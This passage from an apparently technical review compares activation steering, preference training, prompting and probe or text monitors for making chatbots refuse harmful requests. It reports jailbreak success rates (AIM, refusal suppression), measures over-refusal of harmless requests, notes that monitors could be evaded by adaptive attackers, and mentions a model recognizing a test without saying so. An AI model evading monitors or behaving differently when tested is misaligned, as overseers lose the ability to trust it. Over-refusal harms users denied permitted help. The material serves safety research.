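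To find out why, they plotted Qwen's activations at one layer. Harmful requests with a jailbreak prompt lay much closer to harmless requests than plain harmful ones did. A change that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would then affect the jailbreak requests too. The researchers had made the over-refusal direction orthogonal to refusal as it appears in plain requests, but that separation may not hold for requests that lie elsewhere. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the plot shows only two dimensions. Zou and colleagues' harmfulness direction could still distinguish attacks from harmless instructions in Vicuna, so a steering method might use information that is missing from the plot.

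The problem also occurs outside refusals. Goyal and Daumé steered models to rely on a supplied text when it contradicts what the models learned in training. The models relied on the text more often and still answered well without one, but irrelevant or misleading passages more easily led them to wrong answers. In both cases, the side effect appeared only on a kind of input that the researchers had not used to compute the direction or choose its strength. Goyal and Daumé doubt that adding known attacks to the tuning data would solve this, since new attacks may work differently.

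### Which side effects can be forecast

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) tested the cosine rule on a much wider range of behaviours in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They listed 67 behaviours, including conciseness, empathy and recognizing harmful intent, and steered three models towards each one they could reliably control. Another language model rated every answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

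Steering a behaviour had between 22 and 33 detectable side effects on average, out of 66 possible. A typical side effect changed the rating by 0.20–0.25 points, while steering in a random direction changed it by about 0.007. A single pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse in many ways at once, accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. A developer who steers almost any trait should therefore check for this pattern.

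The cosine between two steering directions explained only 1%, 6% and 19% of the variation in side effects in the three models, and the best of several adjusted versions reached 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two behaviours is steered, but the side effects often differ. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18–26% had effects that went in opposite directions like this.

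Changing one meaning can change another even when their directions are orthogonal, because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the direction that later layers respond to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding (1, 0) makes a model more thorough and adding (0, 1) makes it disclose more uncertainty. Suppose later layers set thoroughness by the dot product with (1, −0.5) and disclosure by the dot product with (0.5, 1). Pushing for thoroughness then raises disclosure by 0.5, and pushing for disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.5, although the cosine rule predicts no side effects because the two pushes are orthogonal.

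Ong and colleagues therefore keep the two roles apart. From ordinary, unsteered answers they train a probe r for each behaviour at a later layer, along with a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast for steering along v is

predicted side effect = (Wv) · r

Among the largest tenth of the predicted effects, this method gave the right sign in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. It needs at most about 2,000 unsteered answers per model, whereas measuring all the effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones. It does not reliably predict how large an effect is, which depends mostly on the affected behaviour, since some behaviours change easily whatever one steers. The judge model's ratings also call for some caution, because its rankings agreed closely with a human rater's on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked.

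Geometry can thus help a developer decide what to test first, but it does not replace the tests. Its predictions are good for related word meanings and for different directions for one concept, and fair for whether steering one behaviour will strengthen or weaken another. Ong and colleagues found that a steering direction's cosine with the refusal direction barely predicted its effect on refusals, though some developers treat a low cosine as a sign of safety. Their forecasts also cover only ordinary and borderline requests, so a developer has to attack the steered model to learn whether it has become easier to jailbreak.

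## Comparison with training, prompting and text filters

A developer can also make a chatbot safer without reading or changing its activations, usually by training it on good and bad answers, giving it instructions in the prompt, or running a separate classifier over the text. Most studies of steering compare one steering method with another, so they don't show whether a developer should steer at all. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared internal methods with these alternatives. It used the same examples for training and steering, and tested probes and text classifiers on the same answers.

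### How preference training works

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the original. For each pair, let

m = log(p_new(good) / p_old(good)) − log(p_new(bad) / p_old(bad))

where p_new and p_old are the probabilities that the two models give to a whole answer. Training adjusts the weights to minimize

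loss = −log(1 / (1 + e^(−βm)))

A small β lets the model move further from the original. This study uses β = 0.1. The loss starts at 0.69, because the two models are identical at first and m is 0. If the good answer becomes 10 times as likely and the bad one a thousandth as likely, m is 9.2 and the loss falls to 0.34. Training can change the model wherever that lowers the loss, so nobody has to choose a layer or a direction.

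### Training against steering

Guan and colleagues took 5,406 pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection. They applied DPO and three steering methods to Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B:

- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the difference between the average activations of the safe and unsafe answers.
- Probe steering adds the direction of a linear probe trained to distinguish the two groups.
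- Flow uses a small neural network to move each activation, in three steps, from where unsafe answers lie towards where safe ones lie.

They then sent the models harmful requests with two jailbreaks. AIM asks the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression forbids the usual phrases of a refusal. To test whether the protection lasts, they fine-tuned the models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and attacked them again, without repeating DPO or recomputing the steering. The table shows averages over the three models before and after this fine-tuning:

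| Method | AIM succeeds | Refusal suppression succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.1% → 73.5% | 28.8% → 39.4% | 20.5% → 16.9% |
| DPO | 2.7% → 43.6% | 1.7% → 14.9% | 27.7% → 17.5% |
| CAA | 40.7% → 73.9% | 29.1% → 39.8% | 21.7% → 16.4% |
| Probe steering | 40.9% → 73.5% | 28.9% → 39.1% | 20.3% → 16.4% |
| Flow | 30.8% → 60.2% | 19.8% → 35.8% | 28.1% → 30.8% |

DPO stopped nearly all the attacks, Flow stopped about a quarter to a third of them, and the other two methods had almost no effect. DPO increased over-refusal mainly in the smallest model, where refusals of harmless requests rose from 48% to 69%. In Llama, over-refusal fell slightly. Flow lowered the smallest model's accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test from 58% to 43%.

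On average, harmless fine-tuning undid much of DPO's protection, but the effect varied widely. AIM's success rate rose from 6.7% to 86.9% in the larger Qwen but only from 0% to 2.9% in Llama. Even without DPO, the larger Qwen's rate rose from 23.3% to 96.2%, so the fine-tuning also damaged safety training that the model had before the experiment. On average, DPO still protected the models better than any steering method.

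Flow's durability depended heavily on the layer. With steering at layer 16 in Llama, AIM succeeded 15.3% of the time before fine-tuning and 9.9% after it. With steering at layer 8, AIM succeeded 7.7% of the time before fine-tuning and 71.2% after it, so a developer who chose the layer by its initial result would have picked the less durable one.

CAA and probe steering may have done poorly partly because of how the researchers set them up. Both methods added a direction of length 1 at a strength of 1, which may have been too weak. Higher strengths did not solve the problem. In a wider search with strengths up to 4, the best setting lowered the attack success rate in the smallest model from 61% to 51%, while one setting in Llama raised it from 39% to 62%. The choice of examples used to compute the direction may matter more. Lee and colleagues' conditional steering, which roughly doubled refusals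 of plain harmful requests in another Qwen model, used a vector computed from typical openings of refusals and compliant answers. Safe and unsafe answers differ in many ways besides whether they refuse. The study is therefore stronger evidence for DPO than against every form of steering.

### When examples are scarce

Steering did better than DPO with little data. The next table shows how often refusal suppression succeeded against the smallest model, which it defeated 34.9% of the time without any added protection:

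| Training pairs | DPO | Flow |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.9% | 31.8% |
| 200 | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| 500 | 28.8% | 27.6% |
| 1,000 | 24.0% | 26.3% |
| 2,000 | 12.8% | 26.9% |
| 5,406 | 0.3% | 25.6% |

Flow was ahead up to 500 pairs, but it never stopped more than about a quarter of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. A developer with 200 good pairs would get some protection from Flow and very little from DPO, and would have good reason to collect more pairs. CAA and probe steering hardly improved at any size.

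The quality of the pairs mattered too. Every pair in the table has one safe and one unsafe answer. With all 63,094 pairs in the original collection, which did not meet this condition, DPO still let 9.9% of the attacks succeed. (The larger sets also meant more training steps, so the table does not isolate the effect of data.)

DPO often generalized from one kind of harm to another. In Llama, refusal suppression succeeded on 61% of cybercrime requests without DPO, 42% after DPO on cybercrime examples and 25% after DPO on examples of physical harm. The cybercrime set had about half as many pairs as the physical harm set, which may explain why it reduced the success rate less.

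### Probes against text monitors

Guan and colleagues compared monitors mainly by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of harmful texts a monitor flags against the share of harmless texts it flags, across all thresholds. The area equals the share of harmful-harmless pairs in which the monitor scores the harmful text higher.

Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. Only one of the nine pairs of a harmful and a harmless text is in the wrong order (0.4 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A threshold of 0.75 catches two harmful texts with no false alarm, while 0.35 catches all three with one false alarm.

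The monitors judged answers that Qwen2.5-32B wrote under the same two attacks. The probes read its activations at layer 48. One text monitor was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, fine-tuned on the 20,000 labelled answers used to train the probes. The other was Qwen3Guard, a ready-made guard model with 4 billion parameters. The researchers set the thresholds on separate answers, aiming to flag 5% of the safe ones.

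| Monitor | AUROC | Complete answers: harmful caught, safe flagged | While writing: harmful caught, safe flagged | Typical first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 0.982 | 98.6%, 19.0% | 90.8%, 8.1% | 29% through |
| Rolling probe | 0.971 | 96.2%, 12.2% | 91.3%, 1.7% | 14% through |
| Fine-tuned 7B model | 0.995 | 98.3%, 6.2% | 57.5%, 16.3% | 16% through |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.996 | 96.8%, 5.6% | 94.8%, 5.8% | 3% through |

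The averaging probe had an AUROC of 0.982, which means it put 1.8% of pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer in the wrong order. Qwen3Guard had an AUROC of 0.996 and put 0.4% in the wrong order. The probes also flagged far more than the intended 5% of safe complete answers. Only 51 safe answers were available for setting that threshold, so its position depended on two or three of them. The rolling probe raised the fewest false alarms while the model was still writing, and Qwen3Guard gave the earliest warnings.

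The probe's computational advantage is even larger here than in Cunningham and colleagues' example, because it reads one layer instead of all of them. On an average conversation, the rolling probe adds about 4.5 million operations, while Qwen3Guard adds about 3.4 trillion, roughly 760,000 times as many.

The text monitor is more practical than that ratio suggests. At two operations per parameter, Qwen2.5-32B needs 64 billion operations to write each token of its answers, and Qwen3Guard adds 8 billion, or one-eighth as many. Many developers could accept that increase for a dangerous subject. But for a chatbot with 1.5 billion parameters, the guard would use more than twice as much computation as the chatbot.

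The probe saves no compute if it has to read activations from a model other than the one that wrote the answer. When Qwen2.5-32B processed answers from two smaller models, the rolling probe on its activations reached AUROCs of 0.962 and 0.887, while the best text monitor for each smaller model reached 0.978 and 0.955. Running Qwen2.5-32B over the text also took more compute than either text monitor.

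Another experiment tested whether a model's written reasoning could be used to predict if its answer would be harmful. Probes on the activations of the 32-billion-parameter model as it read the reasoning scored up to 0.696, slightly above the 0.672 of the best text monitor given the same reasoning. But when the comparison was limited to different answers to the same prompt, the best probe scored 0.611 and Qwen3Guard 0.798. Since the probes used the activations of a second model rather than the one that wrote the reasoning, the experiment can't show whether a model's own activations reveal more than its reasoning does.

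### Blocking answers after an alarm

Guan et al. then used the rolling probe to restore the protection that DPO had lost in the larger Qwen. They scored each finished answer with the probe and replaced any flagged answer with a fixed refusal. After harmless fine-tuning, this cut the average success rate of the two attacks from 50.0% to 4.2%, while over-refusal rose from 10.8% to 12.4%. Having the model rewrite flagged answers instead stopped as many attacks and raised over-refusal to only 12.0%, though rewriting was less reliable in other models.

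Blocking also reduced the success rate of attacks on the Flow-steered version from 63.9% to 5.6%. The final rates are so similar that the monitor must account for most of the reduction. Steering harder in response to an alarm was unreliable and sometimes made attacks more successful.

Qwen3Guard, a text monitor, blocks jailbreaks at least as well as the rolling probe. In the smallest model after DPO, blocking with either one reduced the AIM jailbreak's success rate from 18.5% to 2.2%. For refusal suppression, the rate fell from 9.6% to 3.5% with the probe and 1.6% with Qwen3Guard. Neither raised over-refusal, which was already 40.4%. The probe did not save compute here, since it again required running each answer through Qwen2.5-32B.

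None of the attacks was adapted to the defence. An attacker who knew about the monitor could look for wording that avoids an alarm, so the risk from a determined person is probably higher than 4.2%. Some of the control experiments also used only a single training run, so the effect of chance is unknown.

### Prompting against steering

Asking the model is the simplest way to change what it writes. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and steering on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma 2 models. Each method had to bring the concept into answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept (C), relevance to the instruction (I) and fluency (F), and the overall score was their harmonic mean:

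score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. If any rating is 0, the score is 0, so a method gets no credit for a nonsensical answer that includes the concept.

| Method | Steering score | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT, a form of fine-tuning that edits activations | 0.741 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering direction | 0.543 | 0.938 |
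| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear artificial tomography | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

Prompting was much better for control, while simple internal methods were slightly better for detecting concepts. The linear probe was among the worst methods for control, although it was among the best for detection. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, so most of these concepts were easy to recognize from the text alone.

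Prompting also worked better than steering on a more psychological task. In *Evaluating Steering Techniques using Human Similarity Judgments*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked which of two round objects, from a set of 46, was more like a third in either size or kind. For example, a question might ask whether a pea or a tennis ball is closer in size to an orange. Prompted Gemma 2 models answered more accurately than models steered with difference vectors, sparse autoencoders or task vectors (directions that represent a task).

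The researchers also used the answers to draw maps of the objects and compared them with maps drawn from people's answers. No method matched the human maps well, and the matches were especially poor for size. When people judge size, they are still influenced by what kind of thing an object is, whereas a prompted model can largely ignore the object's kind. Success at a task is therefore poor evidence that a model arranges concepts as people do.

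Later work narrowed the gap on AxBench. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that sparse autoencoders did badly partly because their features had poor labels. When they labelled the features with tags from Stack Exchange posts, steering worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but less well than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" to the model, which they consider useful for research but less useful in a product.

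Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, examined what a prompt does to the activations. They found that it changes them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, while ordinary steering pushes equally everywhere. They therefore trained a steering method to imitate prompting:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · z

Here z is the steering direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b determine how strongly to steer at each token. When applied at every layer, the method scored 1.120 on the larger Gemma model and 0.871 on the smaller one, compared with 1.075 and 0.731 for prompting. Its answers on the smaller model were noticeably less relevant. Results for formatting instructions were mixed, but models followed them more often with a prompt and steering together than with the prompt alone. In Mistral-7B, one combination raised success from 61.8% to 85.5%, while coherence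 fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

AxBench measures few side effects. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) added tests of knowledge, mathematics, bias and resistance to jailbreaks, and compared 23 methods, including Heyman and Vandeputte's, on the same two Gemma models. No steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without causing more side effects overall. Steering often still worked when the prompts were in other languages, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

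Steering outperforms prompting on some tasks. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) removes from each steering vector the directions along which other concepts also vary. Prompting was still better on AxBench, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 for steering in Llama-3.1-8B, but steering was better in all three models for truthfulness, personality and emotion. In Gemma-2-9B, a prompt lowered the score for truthful and informative answers from 79.5 to 71.9, while steering raised it to 92.2. Zou and colleagues (2023) also found that a prompt for truthfulness did not help. However, the prompts were short, while the researchers tuned the steering separately for each concept.

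They also tested 20-turn conversations with five concepts. The share of fluent answers that expressed the concept fell from 91% to 71% with a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start) and from 93% to 80% with steering. Few other studies test more than a single answer.

Results on AxBench's concepts provide little evidence about safety. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) criticizes AxBench because its concepts are often very narrow and come from sparse autoencoder features rather than an organized set of behaviours. The AxBench tests also didn't include anyone trying to override the prompt, as a user attempting a jailbreak would.

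### When internal methods are worth choosing

A probe makes sense when a company already runs the model and wants to check every token of a large volume of traffic. The probe can pass suspicious cases to a text monitor, as Google and Anthropic do. If the company can afford to run a good text monitor on all its traffic, Guan and colleagues' results favour the text monitor. An outside developer who would have to run a second large model just to obtain activations has little reason to use a probe.

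Steering is worth trying when there are only a few hundred good training pairs, when its strength must be adjustable, or when prompting has failed, as it has for truthfulness. A prompt is the sensible first choice for changing tone or subject, because it needs no access to the activations and is easy to remove. To make a model resist harmful requests, a developer with several thousand good pairs should start with preference training and repeat the test attacks after every later round of fine-tuning.

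Matched tests like these also leave out the strongest reason to look inside a model, which is to find information it doesn't write down. Harmful answers appear in the text, so a text monitor has all the information it needs to detect them. When Claude Mythos Preview recognized a test without writing so, a monitor that read only its words had much less evidence. A developer may accept a less accurate method for finding such unwritten information because there is no good way to get it from the text.
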